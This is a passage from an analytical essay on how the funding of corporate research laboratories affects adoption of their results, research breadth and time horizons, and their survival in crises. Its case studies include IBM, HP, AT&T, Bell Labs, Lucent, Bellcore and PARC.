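Birnbaum said that at IBM he "practically had to stuff things down their throat". A senior management team usually decided whether to turn a research prototype into a product, and more often than not it rejected the proposal as unnecessary or too risky. IBM also had an Advanced Technology organization, which was supposed to take on work too risky for product developers but not adventurous enough for researchers. Birnbaum's colleagues were unsure whether to pass their results to it or directly to the product divisions. After several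 failures they tended to bypass it, and the two groups largely ignored each other, although their offices were only about four miles apart.

HP's divisions expected a fair share of the company's most advanced products to come from the laboratory. Researchers could follow their technology into a division without worrying whether they could return, because HP would find a job somewhere for a good employee. Birnbaum also credited the founders, Bill Hewlett and Dave Packard, and the research chief, Barney Oliver, who could talk as equals with both product engineers and scientists.

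This shows that adoption can vary widely between laboratories without any difference in unit funding. It is less clear that HP's culture was the cause. The instrument divisions praised HP Labs, but the computer divisions did not. Birnbaum had worked in computing at IBM, so transfer in his own field had gone badly at both companies. The laboratory's support also varied within the instrument business. Birnbaum's interviewer, Chuck House, whose team made logic analyzers for testing digital circuits, recalled that the laboratory helped the oscilloscope teams but that nobody there knew what his team was building.

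Birnbaum also thought many of HP's computing projects had a basic flaw. At IBM, researchers had to declare at the annual review whether a project was science, which IBM judged by its discoveries, or applied work for a customer. Most of the HP projects he inherited tried to be both. The researchers published papers and then built small prototypes that changed one thing and held the rest constant, so the divisions had nothing to take over. A division paying for the work might have objected sooner.

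HP had hired Birnbaum to develop a new family of computers, but engineers in the divisions were already working on a rival design. His team worked out how to build a fast machine that could still run the old software. He said he never found a way to cross the "political chasm" between the two groups. Contracts might not have helped, because the divisions would probably have spent their money on their own design.

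### Easy projects and useful contracts

A company that compares its contract research with its centrally funded research will probably find that its business units use more of the contract work. That would not prove that contracts raise adoption, because the units may buy the projects that were already easiest to use.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects. Fifty are nearly ready, and each has a 60% chance of adoption. The other 50 are far from ready, and each has a 10% chance. The company can expect to adopt 30 of the first group and 5 of the second.

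| Situation | Contract projects used | Centrally funded projects used | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters pays for everything | – | 35 of 100 | 35 |
| Units take over 40 nearly ready projects | 24 of 40 (60%) | 11 of 60 (18%) | 35 |
| The laboratory also replaces 20 distant projects with nearly ready ones, which units buy | 36 of 60 (60%) | 9 of 40 (23%) | 45 |
| Units take over 40 nearly ready projects, and the contracts raise their chance to 80% | 32 of 40 (80%) | 11 of 60 (18%) | 43 |

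In the second row, the company uses exactly as many results as before, even though contract projects appear three times as successful as the others. In the third row, it uses ten more because the laboratory has given up distant research, not because any project has become easier to adopt. Contracts improve how results reach the units only in the last row. To judge whether contracts helped, a company should therefore start with the total number of results it uses, then check whether the mix of projects has changed.

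The StarCo study avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it follows both groups through the reorganization. However, the central unit's task was to develop more general technologies, so implementation may have fallen partly because the inventions were different rather than because the handover got worse.

Few studies compare how much research is used according to who paid for it, and the nearest large comparison concerns universities. Campus Technology's *Corporate-Sponsored Research Just as Accessible as Government Research* (2014) reports that a study led by a professor at the University of California, Berkeley found that industry-sponsored research tended to yield more patents and licenses than federally sponsored research. Companies were no more likely to get exclusive licenses to industry-sponsored research. A license brings an invention closer to use than a patent does, but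 companies presumably sponsor work that already looks useful to them, which weakens this comparison as it does the one between contract and central research.

A company could test the effect of payment with a lottery. Business units would choose projects and commit money to them, and headquarters would then pay the full cost of a randomly selected half. The units would have been willing to pay for every project, so a difference in adoption between the halves would come from who paid in the end. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adoption from 60% to 40%, the company would need about 190 projects, 95 in each half, and HP's whole laboratory had only about 150 in 2007.

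## Does business-unit funding narrow what a laboratory works on?

Business-unit funding could shorten a laboratory's time horizon, reduce the breadth of its work, or both. The evidence on breadth is much better because researchers can measure it using patents.

### A ten-year project at two discount rates

Suppose a project costs $3 million now and will bring in $10 million in ten years. The later money arrives, the less it is worth today, because the company could have invested the cost elsewhere in the meantime. If r is the yearly return that the company requires, known as the discount rate, then

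value today = $10 million ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰.

At a discount rate of 10%, the $10 million is worth $3.9 million today, so headquarters accepts the project. At 15% it is worth only $2.5 million, so a more impatient business unit refuses. The break-even rate is about 12.8%.

The table adds a project that costs the same and pays less, but sooner.

| Project costing $3m | Value today at 10% | Value today at 15% |
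|---|---|---|
| Pays $4.2m in two years | $3.5m | $3.2m |
| Pays $10m in ten years | $3.9m | $2.5m |

Headquarters would accept both projects, but if it could afford only one, it would choose the ten-year project. The unit would buy only the two-year project.

A unit manager may be impatient because managers change jobs. Suppose a manager uses the company's 10% discount rate but has a one-in-five chance each year of moving to another post, and gets no credit for anything that happens afterwards. The manager has an 11% chance of still being there in ten years, so a $10 million return due then is worth about $0.4 million to that manager today. Even if the yearly chance of leaving is just over 4%, the effect is the same as raising the discount rate from 10% to 15%.

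In this example, the unit would receive the whole $10 million. If some of that went to other units, the first unit would be even less willing to pay.

The argument about time also assumes that headquarters is patient, which it may not be. For *Research and Development (R&D) Management and Technical Expertise*, Varma (2000) interviewed scientists at six central laboratories. Some thought their own research managers avoided projects longer than about five years, because a manager who started one would look bad in the meantime and a successor would get the rewards. If headquarters also requires a 15% return, central funding won't save the ten-year project.

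Arora and colleagues take an early example, the chemical company Du Pont, from a history by Hounshell and Smith. In the 1920s Du Pont gave its business units authority over their own research. Researchers in the rayon business had to keep to fibres made from cellulose, and the general manager was reluctant to authorize wider work on synthetic fibres. In 1933 a research manager complained that in about ten years they had only twice worked on anything but the most immediate manufacturing and selling problems. Nylon, Du Pont's great success in synthetic fibres, came from its central research.

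A business unit's researchers can still make discoveries outside their own business. Du Pont's cellulose division, not its paints division, invented the very successful lacquer Duco. Du Pont then needed its central researchers to develop the resins that made Duco suitable for furniture.

### Measuring breadth with patents

A patent cites earlier patents, and later patents may cite it in turn. Patent offices also sort patents into technical fields. Economists use this information to calculate two scores. A patent's originality depends on how widely the patents it cites are spread across fields, and its generality on how widely the patents that cite it are spread. The formula is the same for both:

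1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is the share of the citations that falls in one field.

If a patent cites ten earlier ones, five in optics, three in chemistry and two in electronics, its originality is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

| How ten citations are spread | Score |
|---|---|
| All in one field | 0 |
| Five in each of two fields | 0.50 |
| Five, three and two | 0.62 |
| Two in each of five fields | 0.80 |

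The scores have some technical weaknesses. Two closely related fields count as much as two distant ones. A patent with few citations also gets a low score almost automatically. If only two later patents cite it, its generality can't exceed 0.5, however useful the invention is. Arora and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, so two citations in different fields give a score of 1.

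The more serious limitation is that the formula contains no dates, so it measures the breadth of research but not its time horizon. The short-term coating in the earlier example might well score higher than the drug that took 12 years to find. Some studies also count how often a patent cites scientific papers, which shows how much the invention relies on science. That is a little closer to measuring time horizon, but an invention based on new science can still reach the market quickly.

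### Central laboratories and broader inventions

Argyres and Silverman (2004) compared companies with centralized and decentralized research. Their sample contained 71 large American corporations, according to Arora and colleagues. Argyres and Silverman expected centralized research to influence a wider range of later technologies, because headquarters can co-ordinate work across units more easily than the units can by bargaining with each other. They also expected it to draw on a wider range of earlier technologies.

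The results supported the first prediction but were mixed for the second. Later papers tend to omit this difference. For example, in the introduction to their study of StarCo, Yang and colleagues cite the 2004 work for both broader search and broader impact.

Argyres and Silverman also measured who controlled the research budget, separately from whether the laboratory reported to headquarters or to a business unit. Budget control complemented reporting lines in contributing to the impact of a company's inventions, which suggests that budget control matters even when reporting lines stay the same.

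A comparison between companies can't show what would happen if one of them changed its funding. Companies with broad scientific opportunities may be more likely to set up central laboratories, and they would probably produce broader patents under any funding arrangement.

### Following companies as their funding changed

Argyres and colleagues therefore followed companies over time. Their figures for the headquarters share of the R&D budget came from the Industrial Research Institute's yearly survey of its members from 1991 to 2000, which senior research executives usually answered. The study covered 670 companies over 20 years. Of these, 96 had answered the survey for enough years, and the rest were others in the same industries that held at least 250 patents.

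The study had no funding data for the added companies and assumed their funding did not change. A search of public sources found no funding changes at a random sample of these companies. Leaving out the added companies gave similar results.

Most of the surveyed companies changed their funding only slightly. In nearly 90% of the yearly observations, the headquarters share moved by less than 10 percentage points. The estimates in the table, however, are for a move from a budget funded entirely by business units to one funded entirely by headquarters.

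| Measure | Average score | Change with a full move to headquarters money | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.74 | +0.063 (8.5%) | 0.057 |
| Generality | 0.49 | +0.088 (17.8%) | 0.009 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if funding and breadth were unrelated. The result for generality is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the result for originality falls just short.

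These changes are moderate. An originality of 0.74 is close to the score of a patent whose citations are spread evenly over four fields, and the estimated change would raise the number of fields to about five. For generality, the equivalent number of fields would rise from two to about 2.4.

Among companies that centralized sharply, both scores took three or four years to show a statistically clear rise, and levelled off after five or six. A company that judges a new funding arrangement after two years will probably see little effect on its patents.

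Argyres and colleagues think that part of the explanation is who works with whom. If headquarters controls more of the funding, researchers in one unit have a reason to look for colleagues elsewhere who can help them propose work of wider use. To test this, they linked inventors named on the same patent application and measured the largest connected group in each company. This group contained 57% of the inventors on average, and a full move to headquarters funding was associated with an increase of 18 percentage points in that share.

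These new connections accounted for only about 13–18% of the relationship between central funding and breadth. The rest must have other causes, such as a direct change in what researchers had an incentive to work on.

Argyres and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The companies chose when to change their funding, and a decision to enter new fields might have led a company both to centralize its budget and to broaden its research. The evidence on large changes is also limited, because only seven companies raised the headquarters share by more than 40 percentage points. The main results were similar when companies that made changes that large were excluded.

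### Why the reverse move showed no narrowing

Increases in the headquarters share went with gains of 0.077 in originality and 0.096 in generality. The claim that business-unit funding narrows research is about decreases in that share, and for these the study found no clear effect. Both estimates were smaller than 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.67 and 0.92).

Argyres and colleagues had expected business-unit money to make patents narrower. They suggest that working relationships outlast the funding arrangement that produced them. Any reorganization also introduces some people to new colleagues, which may broaden their work. When a company centralizes, these new contacts and the push to co-operate across units both increase breadth. When it decentralizes, researchers still meet new colleagues, but these colleagues work closer to the researchers' own products, which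 partly offsets the broadening effect. Argyres and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they call for more work on the question in the published version.

These results do not show that business-unit money is harmless. Only nine companies cut the headquarters share by more than 40 points, so the study had little chance of measuring the effect precisely. The p-values imply margins of error of about 0.08 for originality and 0.27 for generality, so the true effect on generality could easily be a loss as large as the gain from centralizing.

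The study also covers each company's whole R&D budget, most of which pays for development. Suppose a central laboratory takes a tenth of that budget, as HP Labs once did, and moves three-quarters of its funding to contracts, roughly as General Electric did. The headquarters share of the company's R&D would fall by only 7.5 percentage points. Even if decentralizing reduced generality as much as centralizing increased it, the estimates would imply a fall of about 1.3% in the average generality of the company's patents. The laboratory's own work could therefore become much narrower without noticeably changing that average.

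There is fairly good evidence that central funding is associated with broader research, but there is no good estimate of how much breadth a central laboratory loses when business units take over its funding.

### Broader research and company performance

Broad research does not always benefit the company that funds it. Arora and colleagues compared 1,290 American companies and confirmed that centralized research relied more on science, covered more fields and had more technical impact. Companies that left more of their patents with business units spent less on R&D and produced fewer patents per dollar, but their sales grew faster and investors valued them more highly.

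The same study found that companies with a corporate laboratory also had higher market values, so its results don't imply that such laboratories waste money. Arora and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the last project each side funds. Business units stop early because they ignore spillovers, so even the last project they accept is probably worth much more to the company than it costs. A central laboratory may continue until it reaches projects that interest its researchers but lose money. A company could therefore gain from having a central laboratory and still gain from moving some of the laboratory's budget to the units.

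The difference in performance may have other causes. Business-unit managers may pursue sales because they want to run a larger unit. Decentralized companies also relied more on buying other companies, which may have added to their growth. Neither Arora and colleagues nor Argyres and colleagues make a causal claim.

A high generality score can even reflect benefits that go to competitors, because it counts citations by any company. IBM's scientists laid the foundations of relational databases, which store information in linked tables, but their work was much less of a success for IBM than for broad research. Arora and colleagues report that IBM's database business seemed unaware of the work until Larry Ellison's start-up, the forerunner of Oracle, had used it. The start-up took the ideas from papers that IBM's scientists had published.

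How headquarters rewards its managers may matter as well as how much it spends on research. Lerner and Wulf, cited by Arora and colleagues, found that long-term incentives for managers were associated with more original and more heavily cited patents in companies with centralized R&D, but found no such relationship in companies with decentralized R&D. Central funding may therefore do little for original research if the person who spends it earns a bonus for this year's results.

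### What scientists and managers say about horizons

Interviews provide more direct evidence about research time frames. Anderson and Butler found that physicists at nearly all of the 15 companies they studied described changes in their work, including shorter time frames. Where business units controlled the money, the work tended to shift towards immediate product needs and sometimes to "fire fighting" in operations.

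Honeywell's research laboratory sought money from different sources depending on how long a project would take. If it expected a product in one to three years, it tried to sell the research to a business unit. For products three to five years away, it looked for government money. It also had to find outside funding for any technology that would need more than five years to reach a realistic prototype demonstration. One such idea was to measure rotation with Bose-Einstein condensates, which are clouds of extremely cold atoms. The laboratory's director said Honeywell itself would never invest in them.

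At Raytheon, business units funded the company's own research, and government agencies paid for more under contract. About a third of Raytheon's research still had a horizon of more than five years. This supports the claim that business units buy short-term research, but it also shows that a laboratory can continue long-term work if someone else pays for it.

General Electric's research seems to have become longer-term when headquarters began to pay for more of it again. By 2004 the company did not expect many of the projects at its Schenectady laboratory to lead to products or services before the end of the decade. But a research manager told Anderson and Butler that General Electric was also pushing its business units to request longer-term work, so the units may have funded some of the longer projects.

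Varma's study covers two laboratories in each of three industries: computers and office machinery, electronics and communications, and pharmaceuticals. In 1996 and 1997, Varma asked 72 scientists and 18 managers what made research difficult. All of them had been at their company for at least five years.

| Obstacle | Scientists who named it (of 72) | Managers who named it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Too much emphasis on general management | 57 | 0 |
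| Ineffective organizational structure | 48 | 2 |
| Move to business-oriented research | 43 | 4 |
| Too little emphasis on long-term research | 40 | 11 |
| Inability to transfer research | 37 | 15 |
| Financial market pressure | 27 | 18 |
| Too many meetings | 18 | 0 |

Among the scientists, 56% said there was too little long-term research, as did 61% of the managers, but the two groups disagreed about the causes. Most of the scientists objected to the move towards business-oriented research, but only four of the 18 managers did. All the managers blamed pressure from financial markets, compared with just over a third of the scientists.

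Scientists and managers both told Varma that business units usually wanted answers to specific, immediate questions and a quick return on their money. Most of the managers also worried that research funds no longer supported work beyond those immediate needs. Their concern matters more than the scientists' complaints because the managers otherwise defended closer links with the business as necessary to compete.

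Both interview studies rely on people's recollections of changes they had lived through, and neither measured how long-term the projects were before and after a change in funding. Scientists who have lost some freedom may remember the earlier period too fondly. Varma's study also has no comparison group of laboratories that kept their central funding.

### Did competition shorten horizons whoever paid?

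Business-unit funding spread in the 1980s and 1990s, when American companies faced much stronger foreign competition. That competition could have led companies both to change how they funded research and to stop doing long-term work. The two changes would then appear together even if the change in funding had no effect on how long-term the research was.

Large companies moved away from science between 1980 and 2006. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that company scientists in a range of industries published less over that period. The value of scientific research to the companies also fell, while the value of their patents held steady. Corporate laboratories increasingly developed and commercialized existing knowledge instead of creating new knowledge.

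The working-paper version by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi links this retreat to globalization and to companies operating in fewer lines of business. It finds less support for the idea that companies merely changed their publication practices or that science became less useful for invention. A company with fewer businesses has fewer places to use an unexpected discovery, so headquarters has less reason to pay for open-ended research. That would reduce long-term work even in a laboratory funded by a corporate assessment.

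If competition was the main cause, research horizons should also have shortened at laboratories that kept their central funding. Several cases fit this prediction. In 1993, IBM limited research unrelated to its products to 3% of research spending, although headquarters probably still paid for most of the laboratory. At Texas Instruments, development had taken precedence over research by 1982, although the company kept a central laboratory until 1997.

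Honeywell may be another case. A researcher there recalled that time frames had once been 10 to 15 years but now rarely exceeded five. Headquarters funded Honeywell's laboratories until 2002, but they had already turned towards technology of commercial interest by the late 1990s. The interviews don't show how much of the change in time frames came before 2002.

The link between competition and research is less simple in other cases. Scientists and managers at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin blamed the decline of basic research on too little competition. One recalled about fifty aerospace companies in the mid-1980s, when an innovation could help win a government contract. After a wave of mergers, only two companies competed for each major contract, and spending profits on basic research no longer gave either an advantage. At Corning, the loss of a near-monopoly in glass for television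 tubes seems to have encouraged broader research, because the company decided not to depend on one field again.

Ownership may matter too. Anderson and Butler found the longest research programmes at General Atomics, the only privately owned company they visited, and thought it faced less market pressure. This agrees with what Varma's managers said about shareholders, but General Atomics is only one company.

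The state of the technology also affects how much research a company needs. Texas Instruments had paid for research on materials that might replace silicon, such as gallium arsenide, but silicon chips kept improving as engineers made their parts smaller. Some managers came to see the research as wasted money. One researcher expected research to become important again once engineers could no longer shrink the parts. By this account, research horizons vary with the opportunities available, and a company might have good reasons to shorten its own for a decade or two.

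Comparing laboratories before and after the 1980s can't isolate the effect of funding, because much else changed at the same time. In *Changing Research Cultures in U.S. Industry*, Giethoorn and Smith summarize another article by Varma, listing ten changes in industrial research. These include the move to business-unit funding, more outsourcing, greater reliance on universities and new ways of evaluating research.

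Honeywell's choice of funding sources is stronger evidence because it concerns projects in the same laboratory at about the same time. All of them faced the same competition, yet the laboratory took the shortest ones to the business units, so competition can't be the whole explanation. This comparison shows which projects the units were likely to buy, but not how much long-term work the laboratory would have done if headquarters had paid for everything. General Electric's experience after 2001 suggests that it might have done more, although General Electric also had a new chief executive who wanted longer-term research and could have caused much of the change there under either funding arrangement.

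To learn how funding affects its research horizon, a company could record at each project's approval who is paying and what year it expects to use the result. After a few years, it could check whether projects funded by business units had shorter horizons and whether the laboratory's average had changed.

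## What happens to the laboratory when the parent company shrinks or splits

Each way of funding a laboratory has a different weakness when the parent company gets into trouble. An assessment on revenue brings in less as soon as revenue falls. A central budget with no fixed rate depends on a few executives' decisions. Business units can cancel their contracts individually, and those with the worst results have the most reason to do so.

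In the earlier example, units A, B and C have revenues of $500 million, $300 million and $200 million, and the laboratory costs $20 million a year. Suppose A's revenue halves or the company sells A.

| Funding | Normal year | A's revenue halves | Company sells A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% assessment | $20m | $15m | $10m |
| Contracts | $20m | $10m if A cancels | $10m, or up to $20m if A's new owner keeps buying |
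| Central budget without a fixed rate | $20m | Whatever headquarters decides | Whatever headquarters decides |

When A's revenue halves, the assessment falls by a quarter, in line with the company's revenue, but under contracts the laboratory could lose half its income. If A is sold, its new owner won't pay an assessment to A's former parent but might still buy research from the parent's laboratory.

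### AT&T's research after 1984

The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 ended the license fee. Seven new regional companies took over local telephone service, while AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. According to the National Academies, AT&T still paid for R&D partly through a tax on its telecommunications revenue. But it now had to compete with companies such as MCI and Sprint, so it could no longer count on that revenue.

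AT&T also had less reason to pay for basic research. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, explains that a monopoly could introduce a disruptive invention slowly enough to earn an adequate return. A company with competitors can't set that pace.

Brinkman told a workshop in 1995 that about three-quarters of AT&T's research at the time of the breakup concerned hardware. After the breakup, AT&T cut its work in the physical sciences considerably and directed what remained towards its business units. Each research manager became responsible for relations with one of the company's 25 or so units.

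Every year the research organization listed its joint projects with the business units, and each unit judged how well the researchers had served it. These judgments went to AT&T's top management and, in Brinkman's words, determined the research budget. Each project also had a leader from the business unit who rated it, and the pay of senior research managers depended on improving that rating every year.

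The two sides also tried to agree on what past joint projects had been worth. Brinkman's favourite example was a speech-recognition system that replaced telephone operators on some calls. He estimated that it saved AT&T $300 million a year. A figure like that is useful to a laboratory when executives are looking for savings, but researchers may neglect whatever the ratings leave out. James McGroddy of IBM, who took part in the same workshop, said people in industry will do what a company measures, "no matter how silly it is".

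Close attention to the current business can also leave a laboratory unprepared for the next one. AT&T expected to invest about $25 billion in wireless communications, but Brinkman could not find enough wireless engineers. His organization had largely left the field 15 years earlier to work on optical communications. It made that move around 1980, when the license fee still paid for research, so business-unit pressure after the breakup can't have caused it.

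The breakup did not reduce the number of researchers. The Bell companies, counting all the successors to the old system, had about 1,200 in 1981 and 1,920 in 1997, according to figures collected by Michael Noll and cited by the National Academies. But participants at a workshop, including former leaders of Bell research, thought that short-term, practical projects had replaced much of the research that scientists used to choose for themselves (Noll, 2003, *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication*).

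### Lucent and the 1% rule

In 1996 AT&T split again. The equipment business became Lucent Technologies, which took the Bell Labs name and most of its people. About a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T in a new organization, AT&T Labs.

The split ended some projects that no one had judged to be bad research. Greg Blonder, a physicist who stayed with AT&T, led a team of 40 people with 20 projects. According to *Corporate Outlays for Basic Research Cut Back Significantly* (Uchitelle, 1996), the team had to abandon four of the projects because they combined its software with the work of hardware specialists who now belonged to Lucent.

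Physicists at Bell Labs welcomed the move to Lucent. One manager told Anderson and Butler that all their work was suddenly relevant, because Lucent made devices. The physicists realized only later that their budget was a percentage of Lucent's revenue. The National Academies put the rate at roughly 1%, plus some government contracts, and thought this arrangement might be a model for other large equipment makers.

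The rule worked well while Lucent was growing. At the end of the 1990s, MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs* described a "remarkable resurgence" and a laboratory that understood business better than before. Then telephone companies stopped buying equipment, and working on products that Lucent could sell was little help to Bell Labs. Lucent lost $11.9 billion and cut 30,000 jobs in its 2002 financial year, according to The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. It also shelved an advanced optical router because its customers had no money for one.

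Berman (2003), in *At Bell Labs, Hard Times Take Toll on Pure Research*, gives the effect on the laboratory.

| Bell Labs research | Mid-1990s | 2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $350m | about $115m | 67% |
| Research staff | about 1,100 | about 400 | 64% |

Some of this fall came from the sale or separation of five large businesses. When Lucent gave up a business, it lost the research money that came from that business's revenue, and some researchers moved to the new companies. This may be why a manager told Anderson and Butler in 2003 that Lucent had cut staff by only about a third since 1996. Many of those who remained soon left. By January 2009, five of the eight Lucent physicists interviewed in 2003 had moved to other jobs and one had retired.

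The license fee had also been 1% of revenue for much of its history, and Bell Labs was stable for decades under it. But that revenue came from telephone subscribers, who pay their bills every month. Equipment suppliers depend on telephone companies, which buy most equipment when they are expanding. The National Academies therefore warn that research funding becomes more volatile when equipment suppliers have to provide it.

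Suppose a telephone company has revenue of $100 million and a network worth $200 million, and spends $10 million a year replacing 5% of the network. If its business is also growing by 5% a year, it needs another $10 million of equipment, so it buys $20 million in total from its supplier. When growth stops, it buys only $10 million. A 1% charge on the telephone company's revenue still produces $1 million for research, but a 1% charge on the supplier's sales falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

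A company can soften such a fall by basing the assessment on average revenue over several years. In the first example, A's difficulties reduce the company's revenue from $1 billion to $750 million. With a five-year average, the 2% assessment would bring in $19 million in the first bad year and would not fall to $15 million until the fifth. The laboratory would have time to shrink through retirements, or the company might recover first. But the units would pay more than 2% of their current revenue just when they could least afford it.

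Lucent's researchers could not rely on the formula alone, because managers still had to decide who would go. In spring 2002 the managers reviewed all 50 of the laboratory's research projects, which Berman says had never happened before, and ranked the groups by research quality and relevance to Lucent. The speech group ranked poorly. Jeff Jaffe, the head of research, thought the field was mature and the next breakthrough was too far away.

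The group had tried to save itself by drawing up a plan, in about a month, for software that would analyse customers' e-mails and calls and reply automatically. Jaffe admired the plan but turned it down because it was too commercial to count as a research project. The rest of the group's work was too far from the business to rank well, and Lucent closed the group in November 2002.

AT&T's share of the old laboratory did no better. According to the National Academies, AT&T cut its support for research from almost $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004, as revenue from traditional telephone service dropped. Some other companies gave up central research. Agere, a chip maker spun off from Lucent, no longer had a central research laboratory by 2003, and Texas Instruments closed its own when it sold its defence business in 1997.

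### Bellcore and its seven owners

The seven regional telephone companies lost access to Bell Labs in 1984, so they set up Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), a laboratory they owned in equal shares. They agreed to have Bellcore do most of their R&D for about the first five to seven years.

Bellcore combined compulsory and voluntary funding. The American Institute of Physics described the arrangement in 1984.

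| Work | Who paid | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research ($72 million) | All seven owners, about $10.3 million each | A council with one vice president from each owner, by vote |
| A special research project for one owner | That owner could request it | A majority had to agree |
| Projects that made up 70% of Bellcore's total funding | The owners, project by project | Each owner chose how far to take part |

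Each of Bellcore's owners had to pay a seventh of the cost of applied research, even if it had been outvoted. The owners took part "at varying levels" in the rest of Bellcore's work, such as software systems and technical standards, according to *Direct Testimony of Michael L. Brosch* (1992). Brosch was an accountant testifying for the office that represents telephone customers in Florida. Southern Bell, the Bell company in Florida, helped fund 702 separate projects in 1991.

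Many regulators still considered research a poor bargain. Brosch proposed temporarily excluding from telephone rates $4.2 million of the $29.1 million that Southern Bell charged to its Florida operations for Bellcore that year. The $4.2 million covered 28 projects, more than half of them in applied research. He objected that the projects were for a future network and might never benefit the people paying for telephone service in 1991, although he did not think Bellcore was inefficient. Some state auditors had gone further in 1988 and recommended disallowing 80% of applied research costs.

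If regulators accepted such proposals, shareholders would have to pay for long-term research, at least until customers benefited. Projects that maintained the existing network met far less resistance, so the companies had a financial reason to prefer short-term work even though the applied research budget was compulsory.

More fundamentally, the owners were becoming competitors. By 1994 US West had bought a quarter of Time Warner's entertainment business, whose cable network covered much of New York, the home market of another owner, Nynex. The Los Angeles Times' *Regional Bells May Spin Off Research Unit* (1994) reports that US West was interested in selling services in New York. It also describes complaints, notably from US West, that Bellcore was costly and unnecessary. The legal terms of the breakup forbade the regional companies to design or manufacture equipment, which added to the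 discontent by limiting what they could do with Bellcore's results.

When a research result helps a second unit of the same company, that is an extra benefit, and it is the main argument for an assessment. Once the second unit becomes a rival, the first may lose customers because of the same result. Headquarters could still force the units of one company to co-operate, but Bellcore's owners had no common headquarters, and the council's votes bound them only as long as they chose to remain owners.

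Brosch quotes Southern Bell's explanation that the regions' interests were "diverging" and that its parent, BellSouth, needed some research of its own. In *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*, Hoke writes that the owners became less willing to use Bellcore, their shared laboratory, and that many of its better senior researchers had been leaving for several years. In April 1995 the owners announced that they would sell Bellcore. One of its directors told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that a consortium no longer made as much sense as it had ten years earlier.

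The owners thus dropped the compulsory research along with everything else. Bellcore had 6,000 employees and a budget of about $1 billion a year, according to Lightwave's *Bellcore sell-off* (1995). Kotelly (1997), in *New owner to unleash Bellcore expertise*, reports that SAIC, which did research and engineering for the US government, bought Bellcore for about $700 million. The laboratory then had to look for money beyond its former owners, and the National Academies say it radically changed the scope and direction of its research.

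Noll's workshop report calls Bellcore a failed consortium. That seems harsh for an organization that served seven companies for more than a decade. But its history shows that a compulsory charge lasts only if someone has the power to keep enforcing it.

### IBM's cuts and Gerstner's decision

IBM Research still got most of its money from headquarters when IBM began to make heavy losses in the early 1990s. IBM was cutting its total staff by about 20% in 1992 and 1993. The research division had already shrunk from about 3,200 people to 3,000, and in 1993 IBM planned to cut a further 12%, according to Physics Today.

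Physicists fared worse than the division as a whole. IBM expected the number working in physics to fall by a third in one year, from about 330 to perhaps 220. It offered researchers who left two weeks' pay for every year of service, but could refuse the offer to people it considered too valuable. It encouraged many physicists who wanted to stay to move into other work, such as software. IBM also closed the internal service that had analysed samples for researchers at its main laboratory.

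James McGroddy, IBM's research director, expected a change of management and feared that a new chief executive would see his division as an ivory tower, so he prepared a report on what research had contributed to the company. When Louis Gerstner took over on April 1, 1993 and asked senior executives to describe their operations, McGroddy's division answered first. Gerstner then spent five hours at the main laboratory, the first IBM site he visited outside headquarters. He had served on AT&T's board and had watched Bell Labs struggle to be useful to its parent.

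McGroddy cut the research budget by 22% over the next two years, mainly by reducing overhead and ending projects that duplicated others or were leading nowhere. MIT Technology Review reports that IBM meanwhile cut its $5.1 billion annual R&D budget by nearly $2 billion, or almost 40%. Research therefore lost a much smaller share of its budget than development did.

At McGroddy's retirement dinner in 1996, Gerstner said that he had considered dividing the laboratory among the business groups, but that McGroddy had made a good first impression on him, which persuaded him not to. Gerstner may have been generous because of the occasion, and he probably had other reasons too. Still, the story shows how much a centrally funded laboratory can depend on one person. IBM might have ended its central research within months if it had had a different chief executive or if the first meeting had gone worse.

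The decision also made recovery possible. By about 1999 the division's budget had passed its old level and its staff was back to about 3,000. But IBM did not restore all the work it had cut. Cherry Murray, who directed physical sciences at Bell Labs, said in 1998 that IBM had lost half its physics researchers and that "what you had is gone". IBM replied that the basic science projects it had ended were unlikely ever to help the company. Readers could not see this loss from the staff total alone, because IBM had also opened laboratories in Austin, Beijing and Delhi.

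### PARC becomes a subsidiary

In 2002 Xerox turned PARC from a corporate laboratory into a subsidiary responsible for its own profits and losses. PARC then had to sell its research to outside customers as well as to Xerox. In 2023 Xerox donated PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute.

PARC survived for two decades after losing its central funding, with income from outside customers that did not depend on copiers. But survival is a low standard for a laboratory, and PARC's researchers must have had less freedom than in the 1970s to hire people first and choose their work later, because customers who pay for a project expect to benefit from it.

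### Protection or exposure?

Walter Robb made General Electric's laboratory earn its project money from the business units, hoping this would stop them from pressing headquarters to close it. The laboratory survived and grew, with new central laboratories in Munich, Shanghai and Bangalore by 2009. But General Electric was very profitable in the years after Robb's reform, so those years offer little evidence of how the contracts would have held up in a crisis.

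Better evidence that business-unit support protects researchers comes from other companies, where executives making cuts seem to have spared work that someone in the business would defend. IBM's cuts affected physicists more than the research division as a whole. Lucent closed its research centres for ecology, psychology and economics, none of which had an obvious customer inside an equipment company. At AT&T, good ratings from the business units helped the research budget and bad ones threatened it.

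There is also evidence that relying on business units leaves a laboratory exposed. At Philips, units cut their research spending when profits were poor. Bellcore's owners could choose most of its projects, but they did not stay committed to it once they started to compete with one another. A unit's support also lasts only as long as the unit's own business. At IBM, the laboratory had a willing partner for joint work on mainframe technology until customers turned to smaller machines.

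Staff numbers allow a rough comparison of three laboratories in trouble.

| Laboratory | Main source of money | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Research, early 1990s | Headquarters | 3,200 to a planned 2,640 (–18%) |
| Philips, plan of 1990 | Contracts for two-thirds | 4,300 to 3,000 (–30%) |
| Bell Labs research under Lucent, mid-1990s to 2003 | About 1% of revenue | 1,100 to 400 (–64%) |

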